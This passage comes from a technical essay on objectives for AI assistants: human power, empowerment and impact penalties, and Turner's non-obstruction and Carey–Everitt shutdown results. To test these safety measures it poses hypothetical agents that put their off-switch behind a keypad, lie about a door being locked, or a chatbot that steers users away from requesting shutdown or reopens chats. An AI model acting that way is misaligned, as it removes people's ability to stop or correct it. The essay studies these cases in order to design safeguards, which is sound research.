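
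The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the assistants that could move any box. It was largest when the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. With this ability, the rate under goal inference rose from 58% to 96%, while the rate under empowerment maximisation went from 31% to 27%, a change well within the margin of error.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the human model explains this result. To estimate the user's empowerment, the assistant simulates a future in which the bystander moves at random. They think the assistant therefore already expects the bystander's movements and has no reason to stop them, whereas the goal-inferring assistant treats those movements as interference. They could test this by replacing the random bystander in the simulations with one that plans its path, and changing nothing else, but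 they report no such experiment.

There are reasons to doubt the explanation. A bystander who moves at random can still get in the user's way, so the user's actions have less effect. Freezing the bystander might therefore raise the estimate even if the assistant expects the movement. The comparison may also favour the empowerment assistant. If the random reference assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too, a trained assistant that rarely does so will look good by comparison.

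The estimate treats the user and the bystander alike. Yang and colleagues define empowerment under the policies that everyone actually follows, but their algorithm tries each possible first action of the person being measured and then moves all the agents at random, including that person. The power estimates for the path planners on the grid therefore assume that they are random walkers. The assistant also moves at random in these simulations, so its training affects the estimate only through the situations it creates, not through what it would do next. For example, an assistant about to block a door would not reduce anyone's estimated power until it had done so.

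### Two studies with real people

Du and colleagues tested their assistant on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The assistant acted as a copilot and could override the player's commands. It received a reward for landing at the right place but could not see where that was. One version also received a bonus for the variance proxy. Each person practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each version, without knowing how the two differed. The order of the versions varied from person to person.

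Players landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. With the bonus, they agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their control over the craft higher (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, but somewhat reduced the player's control of the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and just hovered.

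The copilot did not need to predict the player's actions to be useful, but it did have information about people beyond the random behaviour in the proxy. It had trained for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its last action, and it kept learning while each participant played. Real human behaviour therefore shaped the copilot through its effects on the game, even though the power estimate ignored that behaviour.

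In the study by Ellis and colleagues, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained to end its suggestions where the text became hard to predict. The other was the same language model without this training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which during the sessions.

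| | Trained to stop | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant, and so were the differences in acceptance and deletion. 61% of participants also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but with 18 people that could easily be chance. The trained assistant had a higher acceptance rate but made fewer suggestions, which works out at roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person, against 21 for the untrained one. Ellis and colleagues report no solve rate for the participants, so the study shows that people preferred the trained assistant and discarded less of its work, but it doesn't show that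 they could achieve more with it.

They do report solve rates for simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. When the language model Gemma-3-27B-it played the programmer, the solve rate was 17.6% with the trained assistant and 7.0% with the best alternative. When a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played the programmer, the rates were 28.2% and 17.0%. But whichever model played the programmer also wrote the programs that the assistant learned from, so the human model in training matched the simulated person in the test unusually well.

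Both studies suggest that an assistant can be useful without a list of possible goals or a theory of how people make mistakes. Both still make assumptions about behaviour, since one uses random actions and the other a language model's predictions. The assistants gave help that almost any pilot or programmer would want, by steadying the craft or completing a line the programmer was about to type. Neither study compared two human models under the same objective, or measured how well the participants could pursue a wide range of goals, so neither can show how far a wrong model would distort an estimate of their power.

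## How assuming an optimal human misdirects an assistant

The harm from a wrong human model is easiest to see in situations small enough to solve exactly. Heitzig and Potham work through several, each with one person and a handful of states. In most of them, the person makes mistakes at a rate the robot knows. Setting that rate to zero in the same formulas gives the choices of an assistant that assumes the person is optimal.

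These results are about toy models. Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper. Their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, includes one simulation, in which a robot unlocks a door for a simulated person, but it does not test menus, confirmations, lessons, dangerous tools or commitments.

### Menus that are too long

A robot can put any number of buttons on a panel. Each button brings about a different outcome, and the person wants exactly one of those outcomes. An optimal human always presses the right button, so a panel of k buttons gives them log2 k bits of power. An assistant that assumes the person is optimal therefore has no reason to stop adding buttons.

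For a Boltzmann-rational person, whose reliability is beta (β), the right button has value 1 and the others have value 0, so

chance of pressing the right button = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Putting this chance into the bit formula for all k goals gives

power = log2 k + ζ log2(e^β) − ζ log2(e^β + k − 1)

An extra button raises the first term, because there is one more goal to count. It also makes the last term subtract more, because the person is more likely to press a wrong button. Differentiating with respect to k shows that the two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), or

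best k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β at 3 and zeta (ζ) at 2, the best panel has about 19 buttons.

| Buttons | Chance of the right one (β = 3) | Power of this person, in bits | Power of an optimal human, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 | 9.97 |

An assistant that assumes an optimal human would replace the 19 buttons with 1,000 and count this as a gain of 5.7 bits, when the person would lose almost 3.8 bits. Already at 364 buttons, the person would have no more power than with a single button. The last figure in the person's column is negative because this toy model counts only the goals on the panel. Under Heitzig and Potham's full measure, it would be about 0.47 bits, and the best number of buttons would be the same.

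A rough estimate of β does far less damage than assuming it is infinite. If the true value is 3 and the assistant guesses 4, it offers 54 buttons and the person has 2.03 bits. If it guesses 2 instead, it offers 6 buttons and the person has 1.94 bits. Either mistake loses the person less than half a bit.

The result depends on what kind of mistakes people make. An epsilon-greedy person who slips 10% of the time presses the right button at least 90% of the time, however many buttons there are. With 1,000 buttons they would have 9.66 bits, so an assistant using this model would also keep adding more. A long menu does harm only if each new option makes a mistake more likely. The Boltzmann rule assumes this, and probably overestimates how often people make mistakes with a well-organised menu, since someone who knows the name they want can find it easily in an alphabetical list of 1,000.

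Even 19 buttons may be too many, because the person still gets the wrong outcome 47% of the time. The error rate at the best panel size stays close to one half for any larger β when ζ is 2. Raising ζ to 3 reduces the best panel to 10 buttons and the error rate to 31%. Heitzig and Potham chose 2 for reasons of symmetry, so the formula gives a designer little guidance on how many errors a real person should have to tolerate.

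Empowerment also favours giving people more options. In a one-step world where every outcome is a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that a fully rational person's empowerment never exceeds their power with ζ at 1. This bound can fail when the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower their power but don't change their empowerment.

Empowerment has another problem, which remains even if the person chooses perfectly. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has three steps and wants one of four outcomes. A robot can either enable the controls for those outcomes or block them and enable a board of seven switches unrelated to what the person wants. At the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or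 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful controls, they can bring about one of four outcomes at one of three steps, or do nothing, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore enables the board, where the person can't achieve any of their goals.

An assistant that assumed an optimal human and scored only the four outcomes would make the right choice. But a designer who doesn't know what people want may count every setting of the switches as a possible goal. An optimal human could reach 64 of these settings in three steps, and so would have 6 bits at the board, compared with 2 for the four outcomes.

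Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ranked the states in 1,000 random one-step worlds, each with 50 states, a rational person and no useless switches. They ranked the states once by empowerment and once by a quantity that always rises with the person's power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Even under these conditions, the two measures often disagree about which state is better for the person.

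### Obeying without asking

In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person tells a robot to do A or B. The robot can obey at once or ask for confirmation in case the order was wrong. The order and each confirmation are wrong with probability ε, independently of one another. The robot acts if the order and all the confirmations agree, and otherwise the exchange starts again.

Let k be the number of answers the robot requires, counting the original order. All of them are right with probability (1 − ε)^k, and all are wrong with probability ε^k. Otherwise the exchange restarts, which happens with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k. With a discount factor γ for each answer, the person's capability for the thing they want is

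C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q)

The numerator is the discounted chance of success in the first round. Dividing by the denominator adds the chances of success after one restart, two restarts and so on. The table gives C for a discount factor of 0.99.

| Error rate | Obey at once | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.990** | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | **0.964** | 0.958 |
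| 20% | 0.792 | 0.914 | **0.930** |
| 48% | 0.515 | **0.519** | 0.499 |
| 50% | **0.495** | 0.480 | 0.445 |

An assistant that assumes an optimal human uses the top row. In that row, asking for confirmation only causes delay, so the assistant obeys at once and expects a score of 0.990. If the person errs 10% of the time, they get 0.891, whereas one question would have given them 0.964. In bits, they have 0.67 instead of 0.89.

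At this error rate, one confirmation raises the chance that the robot eventually does the right thing from 90% to 98.8%. A second raises it to 99.9% but lengthens the average exchange from 2.4 steps to 4.1, and the extra delay outweighs the gain in accuracy. According to the 2025 paper, the robot would ask twice in this case, but the paper's formula doesn't discount the first round, which makes long exchanges look better than they are.

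The best number of confirmations rises with the human's error rate and then falls. Below an error rate of about 1%, the robot should obey without asking for confirmation. It should do the same near 50%, because the answers carry almost no information and a person who wants to confirm a correct order will often fail to.

This result depends on the model's assumption that errors are independent, which fits a slip of the finger better than a misunderstanding. Someone who has confused A with B will confirm the wrong choice every time, so asking them to confirm adds delay without correcting anything. At a 10% error rate, asking would lower the score from 0.891 to 0.882.

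The robot also gives no weight to the person's later power. If it did, it would ask more often, because obeying ends the person's chance to change their mind. This applies even if the person never makes mistakes, so such a robot might delay obeying an optimal human too. The finding that a robot obeys immediately when it assumes the human is optimal therefore holds if the robot ignores later power, but may not hold if it takes later power into account.

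### Lessons that add nothing to the score

Teaching changes which policies a person can find and carry out, but not which policies exist. An optimal human already follows the best existing policy for every goal, so an assistant that assumes the human is optimal will calculate that a lesson has no value. If the lesson takes time, the calculated value is negative because the lesson delays every goal.

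In the earlier workshop example, the real person had a 0.5 chance of rewiring the lamp. Suppose an assistant can spend an hour either teaching them to rewire it, which would raise that chance to 0.9, or installing a lathe. The lathe would make a fifth goal possible, turning a wooden bowl, and this person would have a 0.1 chance of achieving it.

| | Optimal human, in bits | Real person, in bits |
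|---|---|---|
| Workshop as it is | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| After the lesson | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| With the lathe | 2.32 | 0.63 |

The assistant that assumes an optimal human installs the lathe. The person would have gained about 45 times as much from the lesson.

An assistant that assumes an optimal human would also undervalue clearer instructions and simpler controls. An optimal human can operate any working control panel, whether its labels are in plain English or an engineer's abbreviations, so the assistant would have no reason to replace the abbreviations.

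Telling the person a fact can still have value if the modeller lets the optimal human see only what the real person sees. Giving the person at the keypad the code would then have value, but explaining how to find the prime factor on the note would still have none, so an assistant built this way would pass on information but never teach a method.

Replacing the optimal human with a Boltzmann-rational one does not solve the problem by itself. If β is fixed, a lesson can't raise it, so the lesson again has no value unless it affects the outcome in some other way. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting β depend on the state of the world, which would give the robot a reason to bring about states in which people choose better. On the panel of 19 buttons, a lesson that raised β from 3 to 4 would raise the person's power from 2.40 to 3.43 bits, while an optimal human's power would stay at 4.25 bits.

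Heitzig and Potham have an "intuition" that the robot would teach people useful skills, but they do not prove it. Whether the robot would teach depends on whether the human model includes learning.

The same omission weakens one of their safeguards. To discourage the robot from making people dependent on it, they propose including a small chance of its breaking down in its model of the world. A robot that accounts for its own possible failure has a reason to leave people able to manage alone. But suppose a robot breaks down after doing someone's accounts for ten years. The person may have forgotten how to do them, while an optimal human would still do them perfectly. An assistant that assumes an optimal human would therefore count the loss of tools and access, but not the loss of skill.

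### Dangerous tools that look free

The 2025 paper studies dangerous means with an extreme example in which a robot can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Suppose that while awake and without the pill, the person can count on achieving the equivalent of 100 goals, or 6.64 bits. Having the pill adds at most one more goal, being in a coma. Once in the coma, they can achieve only one goal, staying alive, and have 0 bits.

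An optimal human takes a pill that causes a coma only if they want to be in a coma. If an assistant assumes the person is optimal and expects no one to want a coma, it hands over the pill, because under that assumption the pill raises the person's power by up to 0.014 bits with no downside. But a real person might mistake the pill for a painkiller. If the chance of this is one in a thousand at each step, they have a 63% chance of being in a coma within 1,000 steps.

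The paper also derives that, with a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 goals, the robot should provide the pill only if the person's chance of taking it is below about one in a million per step. The threshold is this low because the gain is tiny and the loss is large and permanent. The same calculation could lead a robot to withhold ordinary tools from people it judges unreliable.

Assuming an optimal human removes the reason for precautions against less extreme dangers. A blade guard slows down a user who would never have touched the blade, and an undo button doesn't help someone who never presses the wrong key. If either takes time to install, an assistant that makes this assumption would leave it out.

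An optimal human will not take the pill by accident but may take it deliberately. Heitzig and Potham's robot predicts behaviour by averaging over possible goals. If a coma is one of 101 equally weighted goals, the robot predicts about a 1% chance that the human will take the pill on purpose. That is far above the threshold, so the robot will withhold the pill. Offering it therefore appears harmless only if the designer leaves such goals out of the predictions or gives them almost no weight.

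The saturation problem also arises with harmful goals. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that their robot will be especially reluctant to provide the means for deliberately harming others, because it gives extra weight to people who have little power. Under assumed optimality, this reluctance could disappear when the means are a piece of knowledge. An optimal human who wanted to poison someone could work out a recipe from public sources, so supplying the recipe would not change the predicted danger, even though it would make a real person who could never have worked it out more dangerous.

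### Commitments and knowledge of the AI's plans

A perfectly skilled person may still not know what an AI will do. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a person who has two buttons and wants a robot to do either A or B. The robot can do one of the tasks without asking. It can commit to doing A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2, and tell them so. Or it can plan to respond the same way without telling them.

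In the last case, the person has no reason to prefer either button, so they press one at random and get what they want half the time. With ζ = 2, their power is log2(2 × 1/4), or −1 bit. The table compares this with the score from an assistant that wrongly assumes the person knows its plan.

| What the robot does | Power if the person does not know the robot's plan | Power if the assistant assumes they know it |
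|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Commits to a response for each button | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Plans the same responses but does not tell the person | −1 bit | 1 bit |

The assistant in the last column sees no benefit in making a commitment. If announcing one took any time, the assistant would leave the buttons unexplained. The person would then be worse off, by this measure, than if the assistant had done A. The modelled person's skill is the same in both columns, so the error comes entirely from what the assistant assumes the person knows about the assistant.

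This assumption is easy to make by accident, because the usual calculation of optimal power finds the best response to the AI's actual policy, including parts nobody has told the person about.

Heitzig and Potham prove (Proposition 9) that, for a perfectly rational person, a robot's committing to the policy it would have followed anyway is at least as good as its following that policy silently, and usually better. The result assumes that the person thinks the robot might take any action it has not ruled out, that the robot can commit to any deterministic policy, and that the person doesn't care about the commitment for its own sake.

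The commitment doesn't change the robot's behaviour, so anything the person could have done before would work equally well now. But they now know how the robot will respond, so they can choose their best response. Their chance of success therefore can't fall for any goal, and it will rise for any goal where they would otherwise have guessed wrong.

According to the proposition, this policy is also the best one to commit to, but the two-button example contradicts this. If the person does not know the plan, always doing A gives them 0 bits and responding to the buttons gives them −1, so without a commitment the robot would always do A. If the robot commits to a policy, always doing A still gives 0 bits, but responding to the buttons gives 1. The proof supports only a comparison between committing to a policy and following the same policy without announcing it.

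Assuming perfect rationality also makes commitments look more useful than they would be in practice. The person in Proposition 9 can absorb a description of the robot's behaviour in every situation. Heitzig and Potham accept that a robot usually could not communicate so much, so they suggest a limited number of buttons, each labelled with one policy. The robot would sort the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, find a good policy for each group, and repeat the sorting until the groups stop changing.

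The person still has to understand the labels and choose among them. In the two-button example, with ζ = 2, a commitment beats doing A only if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time. An assistant that assumes an optimal human would expect the person to press the right button every time, however obscure the labels.

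## How the assumption weakens limits on an agent's impact

An assistant that overrates people's abilities offers them help they can't use. An impact-penalised agent that makes the same mistake can do more damage, because it may take away something people depend on and calculate that they have lost nothing.

### The penalty in attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation is a precaution against badly chosen rewards. Designers can correct a reward function after they see an agent misbehave, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already wrecked expensive equipment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore add a set of auxiliary rewards, which need have nothing to do with the task. The agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

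penalty = the sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q(action) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took the action now and then followed the best policy for that auxiliary reward. Q(doing nothing) is the same total if it waits for one step first. The agent then maximises

task reward − λ × penalty / scale

where λ sets how cautious it is. The scale can be the sum of the Q(doing nothing) values, which keeps the result from depending on the units of the rewards.

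The formula uses absolute differences, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. If it penalized only losses, an agent could hide from its designers without penalty, because hiding lets it keep abilities it would have lost if they had switched it off.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. On small grids, Turner and colleagues drew 30 by default and found that as few as five could be enough to make the agent careful. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random reward prevented many side effects in more complex settings.

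Every Q in the formula describes what the agent can do. Two of the five test grids contain a person, but the agent has no estimate of that person's abilities. If it bumps into the person and removes them from the grid, it is penalized because the agent itself can no longer reach some states of the grid.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) point out three limits of the original method: it requires optimal Q-values for the auxiliary rewards, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. They replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. In principle, an overseer could score what a real person would still be able to do after each action.

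### Two doors

A penalty that protects people directly would replace the agent's Q-values with people's attainable utilities:

penalty = the sum over goals P of |V_P(pol(P)) after the action − V_P(pol(P)) after doing nothing|

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method. When its task ends, the agent receives extra reward based on how well others can be expected to do afterwards. In one variant, it gets less reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but no extra for leaving them better off. The others follow policies they have already acquired. The designer has to supply the value functions, and with them a model of how people behave.

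Suppose an agent that looks after a house has to stop a draught in one of two ways. It can replace the front door with an airtight one that has a keypad lock, without telling the resident the code, or it can brick up the cellar door, which already has a keypad lock whose code nobody knows. The resident currently gets through the front door 95% of the time and fails the rest because the latch sticks. Both keypads work like the one in the earlier example, with six digits and three tries.

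| Action | Optimal human's chance of getting through | Penalty | Real person's chance of getting through | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the front door | 1 before, 1 after | 0 | 0.95 before, 0.000003 after | about 0.95 |
| Brick up the cellar door | 1 before, 0 after | 1 | 0.000003 before, 0 after | 0.000003 |

An agent that assumes an optimal human replaces the front door and locks the resident out, rather than bricking up the cellar door, which would cause no practical loss to anyone. With a realistic model of the human, it would brick up the cellar door instead.

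Increasing λ to make the agent more cautious makes it even more likely to lock the resident out, because λ multiplies a penalty of zero for the front door and a penalty of 1 for the cellar door.

The original penalty, on changes in the agent's own abilities, would not apply to the new front door either, because the agent set the code and can get through as easily as before. Turner hoped that a correctable robot would protect people indirectly, and that could still happen here if the resident can reach the robot and tell it to put the old door back.

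If the optimal human could see only what the resident sees, the penalty for this keypad would return. As with the three doors earlier, there would still be no penalty for obstacles to a person's reasoning or speed.

The same gap affects the off-switch. Suppose the penalty includes the goal of switching the agent off, and the agent moves its switch behind a keypad. An optimal human who knows every code can still reach the switch, so the agent receives no penalty for making itself almost impossible to stop. It also receives no penalty for lying. If the agent tells the resident that an unlocked door is locked, the resident may never try it, but an optimal human who sees the full state of the world opens it anyway.

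These examples use one goal at a time, but summing over many goals won't necessarily fix the problem. An optimal human with a networked computer can already achieve most goals nearly as well as possible, so the penalty would respond mainly to drastic changes, such as the person dying or losing the connection. Ordinary problems, such as a confusing form or a missing instruction, would barely affect it.

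### Turner's non-obstruction condition

A sum lets the agent pay for a serious loss on one goal with a good result on its task. Non-obstruction, which Turner proposed in 2020, allows no such trade. It requires that, for every goal P in the chosen set S,

V_P(pol(P), AI on) ≥ V_P(pol(P), AI off)

Turner illustrated the condition with a small game. When the AI is off, the person chooses between two outcomes. When it is on, the AI chooses among those two and a third, and the person has no further move. Whatever the AI picks, it obstructs someone who would have preferred an outcome they could have reached alone. The AI could avoid this only if the person still had a choice after switching it on.

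He added that S should exclude goals that every AI obstructs, such as a world where nobody ever switches on an AI. He also said that the values should cover a reasonable period, such as a year, and that the condition may allow a tiny decrease.

Turner intended pol to reflect people's actual abilities, and said that an analysis that ignored them would be obviously flawed. His treatment of manipulation depends on this. If you ask an AI for help choosing shoes, and you end up with blue ones whatever you wanted at the start, the AI has obstructed most of the preferences you might have had. But if humans are assumed to act optimally, you would have ignored the sales talk and bought the shoes you wanted, so the same AI would obstruct nothing.

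He also considered a superintelligent AI that cares only about making paperclips. It would leave ordinary people almost no ability to achieve anything else. If people were far more intelligent, he argued, switching the AI on might not matter much, because it couldn't get in their way. Whether an AI obstructs someone therefore depends on the person as well as the AI.

### Collman's dilemma

In a reply to Turner, Joe Collman argued that the condition causes problems whether pol describes a capable person or a fallible one.

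If pol is always good at achieving its goal, an AI can satisfy the condition by helping people who act well and ruining everyone else. For example, an AI could give each person a machine that makes anything they describe but destroys their town if the description contains a mistake. An optimal human makes no mistakes, so the machine raises their attainable utility for almost every goal. Real people make mistakes and would soon lose everything, and the condition would not prevent this.

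If pol is realistic, the AI has to preserve what people would achieve by mistake. Collman imagined that, without the AI, people with many different goals would accidentally turn the world into a paradise for lovers of 1980s hairstyles. Anyone who wanted that would do extremely well with the AI off, so a non-obstructive AI has to let them do equally well when it is on. This may require irreversible steps before people have worked out what they want, and the AI would have to support those steps even if most people would later regret them. Collman thought many smaller mistakes, each affecting a few goals, were more likely than one mistake affecting them all.

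The problem extends to information. Collman described two goals that people can't yet tell apart. Suppose they are planting a forest and haven't decided whether to maximize wildlife or stored carbon. They think one planting plan is best for both. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for carbon and much better for wildlife. For each goal, the table scores each plan as a fraction of the better plan's result.

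| What the AI does | Wildlife | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Stays off, or says nothing | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Explains the other plan | 1.00 | 0.99 |

If people hear about the other plan, they will sensibly choose it while they are undecided. Someone who turns out to want carbon then gets 0.99 instead of 1.00, so the AI has obstructed that goal. To satisfy the condition exactly, the AI has to avoid mentioning the plan. If the two goals are equally likely, this lowers the expected score from 0.995 to 0.70.

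Collman objected more broadly to any rule that prefers a small gain on one goal over a small loss on one goal combined with large gains on all the others. This objection would apply even if people were perfectly rational. Human error makes the problem worse, because mistakes can give some goals a high value when the AI is off, and the AI must then protect these accidental successes.

Even generous help can fail the test when people make mistakes. Turner suggested that an AI could empower people with opposite goals by giving them a lot of money and shutting down. Collman replied with the case of someone who wants less of something but uses faulty software that produces more of it. Extra money would lead them to produce even more of it. It would be better for the AI to tell them about the fault, but even a short delay to fix it might set back another goal.

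### Turner's replies and the 98% margin

Turner answered that non-obstruction was a way of analysing AI systems, not a rule he was proposing for an AI to optimise. Calculating what people could achieve for every goal would be extremely hard. He wanted the condition to explain why people might want an AI they can correct, and he thought strange combinations of AI and human policies were mostly irrelevant to that. He noted that a correctable AI doesn't lead to good outcomes either if the people correcting it are bad at pursuing their goals.

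He doubted that people's abilities would be as uneven as Collman feared. He thought people can usually find reasonable ways to pursue different goals. Collman thought this assumed away the danger of catastrophic mistakes, which was the reason for worrying about AI in the first place.

They also disagreed about what "AI off" should mean. If people who leave one AI off will switch on another that destroys the world, almost anything the first one does counts as an improvement. Turner gave the milder example of a series of systems that each push people to click on more adverts and take away a little of their control. A weak but helpful AI that arrives after them may count as non-obstructive, even though it would have been much more useful to people who still had that control. Turner therefore suggested comparing each AI with a fixed earlier state, such as the early 21st century.

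Collman doubted that anyone could cleanly define a world without powerful optimisers, since people might become powerful optimisers by improving themselves. He also described a case where a generous comparison allows a second AI to lock in a narrow outcome. The first AI would then have to protect that outcome or shut down, even if it could reverse it.

After talking with Turner, Collman added a note saying that they agreed the information problem was real and that Turner had proposed a margin to deal with it. For every goal, the AI would have to preserve at least 98% of the value there would be with the AI off. In the forest example, explaining the other plan preserves 99% of the value for the carbon goal, so the AI may explain it. Collman agreed that a margin would cover the likely cases. He thought that even a few thousand years of reflection before people commit to a goal would probably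 reduce the value by less than 2%.

The right size for the margin is unclear. Collman wanted a function that would calculate it for a given set of goals, but didn't see how to build one. If the other plan were only 95% as good for carbon, the AI would have to keep quiet again, however much wildlife people lost as a result. A percentage also works for a chance of success, which has a meaningful zero, but is a problem for a score that can be negative or whose zero is arbitrary.

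Small losses can accumulate too. If 35 AI systems arrive one after another, and each preserves 98% of what people could achieve just before it, about 49% of the original level remains. Turner's fixed comparison would prevent this because it would measure every system against the same starting level.

### A fully informed baseline

Collman tried another repair, which compares the AI with people who have all of its knowledge but have it switched off. The AI would have to do at least as well as they would for each goal, so it would gain nothing by hiding information. In the forest, informed but undecided people would choose the other plan and score 1.00 for wildlife and 0.99 for carbon. The AI would match them if it explained the plan but fail on wildlife if it said nothing.

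He soon came to doubt this version. Telling an AI to assume that people know everything it knows gives it an unrealistically capable pol. The AI could then take actions that are good for such people but disastrous for real ones, as with the machine that punishes mistakes. Collman thought that assumptions of this kind were safe only if they were true. He had the same doubt about another reader's suggestion that people tell the AI their goals weren't the narrow kind that a mistake would favour.

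His doubt is strongest if the informed person appears on both sides of the inequality. A designer could instead use the informed person only for "AI off" and keep the real person for "AI on". The machine would then fail the test, because real people would lose their town. But to pass, an AI would have to make real people as powerful as people who know everything it knows. Few people could absorb that much, so perhaps no AI would pass.

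Collman also considered dropping the separate checks and maximising total attainable utility over all the goals in S. He later wrote that this missed the point, because it looked nothing like corrigibility. An AI that maximises this total can override people on some goals whenever the gains on others are large enough.

Turner's reply that the condition is only for analysis answers part of the objection, because an AI that never optimises for non-obstruction has no reason to hide the forest plan to satisfy it. But an analyst who applied the exact condition would still call the honest AI obstructive and the silent one acceptable. The margin corrects that verdict when the loss is small. For larger trade-offs, the analyst must still judge whether a loss on one goal is enough to call the AI obstructive, whatever its effect on the others.

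A capable pol is as much a problem for analysis as for optimisation. An analyst who assumes people act optimally would calculate zero loss from the keypad on the front door and approve it, and a 2% margin would not change the result. Turner avoided this by intending pol to be realistic, but he also said nobody can work out such a function. The condition therefore describes what people should want from an AI but does not give an inspector a usable test.

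### Requiring a vigilant person

A result proved for every kind of human behaviour that meets some minimum standard does not require a full description of pol. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove a result of this kind for shutdown in *Human Control*. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot acts, the person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the chatbot then decides whether to comply. It might shape the conversation so that the person never asks, or open a new chat window when they do.

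Their minimum standard is vigilance. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever

expected utility if the AI carries on < expected utility if it shuts down

Both sides measure what is good for the person, given the information they have and the AI's actual policy, including what it will do later. A vigilant person may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.

An AI is obedient if it always shuts down on request, including on requests the person wouldn't make in practice. An AI ensures vigilance if the person is vigilant with probability 1 when the AI follows its policy. It can do this by, for example, giving the person honest information.

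Carey and Everitt then change the person's utility function and, along with it, the rule by which they decide whether to request shutdown. Each pair of changes corresponds to a goal P and the behaviour pol(P), but the modeller doesn't have to say which behaviour goes with which goal. The pair preserves vigilance if the person stays vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before. An AI is non-obstructive for a pair if letting it run is at least as good for the changed person, on average, as shutting it down. The theorem says that

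an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every pair of changes that preserves vigilance.

One direction follows from considering each thing the person might observe. If carrying on would be worse than shutdown, the vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. The average over all possible observations is therefore no worse than shutdown.

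For the other direction, suppose the person fails to request a needed shutdown one time in a thousand. Carey and Everitt construct a utility function with a huge penalty in exactly those cases. If the person gains 1 in each of the other 999 cases and gets 0 from shutdown, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to make the average negative. A similar construction works for an AI that sometimes disobeys.

Turner compares leaving the AI on with never having switched it on, while the theorem compares leaving it on with shutting it down now. Suppose the agent in the house installs the keypad and opens the door whenever the resident asks. If it shuts down, the resident is stuck outside, so letting it run is better for almost every goal they might have. The agent is therefore non-obstructive in the theorem's sense, because it has made the resident depend on it. It is still obstructive in Turner's sense, because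 the resident was better off with the old door.

Carey and Everitt close this loophole with a third requirement, caution, under which shutting the AI down must not leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility. They call an AI shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that such an AI never harms the person on average. They suggest methods such as attainable utility preservation for achieving caution. The version that measures the agent's own abilities may not be enough in the house example, because an agent that knows the code keeps all its abilities when it changes the lock.

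### How much vigilance asks of people

Vigilance is a weaker requirement than optimality. A vigilant person only has to recognise when an AI should stop, and doesn't need a good plan for each goal. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant without understanding anything, but gets no use from the AI. To be vigilant and still benefit from the AI, a person has to tell harmful behaviour from useful behaviour.

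People also have to recognise every occasion when they should stop an AI. If there are 100 such occasions and a person has an independent 99% chance of recognising each one, the chance of recognising them all is only 37%. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement, and they expect existing methods to fall short of it in some cases.

The definition also assumes that people can draw conclusions from what they see. An AI might publish a 10,000-page plan in which a serious harm follows from a detail on page 6,000. The person has the plan, so the expected utility given their information includes the harm. If they read it all and miss the implication, they are not vigilant. A vigilant person therefore resembles an optimal human with the real person's information, but only when deciding whether to stop the AI.

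Carey and Everitt mention several ways to help, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person or training the AI to describe the consequences of what it intends to do. These make mistakes less likely but don't rule them out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes vigilance in one of its proofs, meaning that the human shuts the AI down whenever the expected utility of its task is negative.

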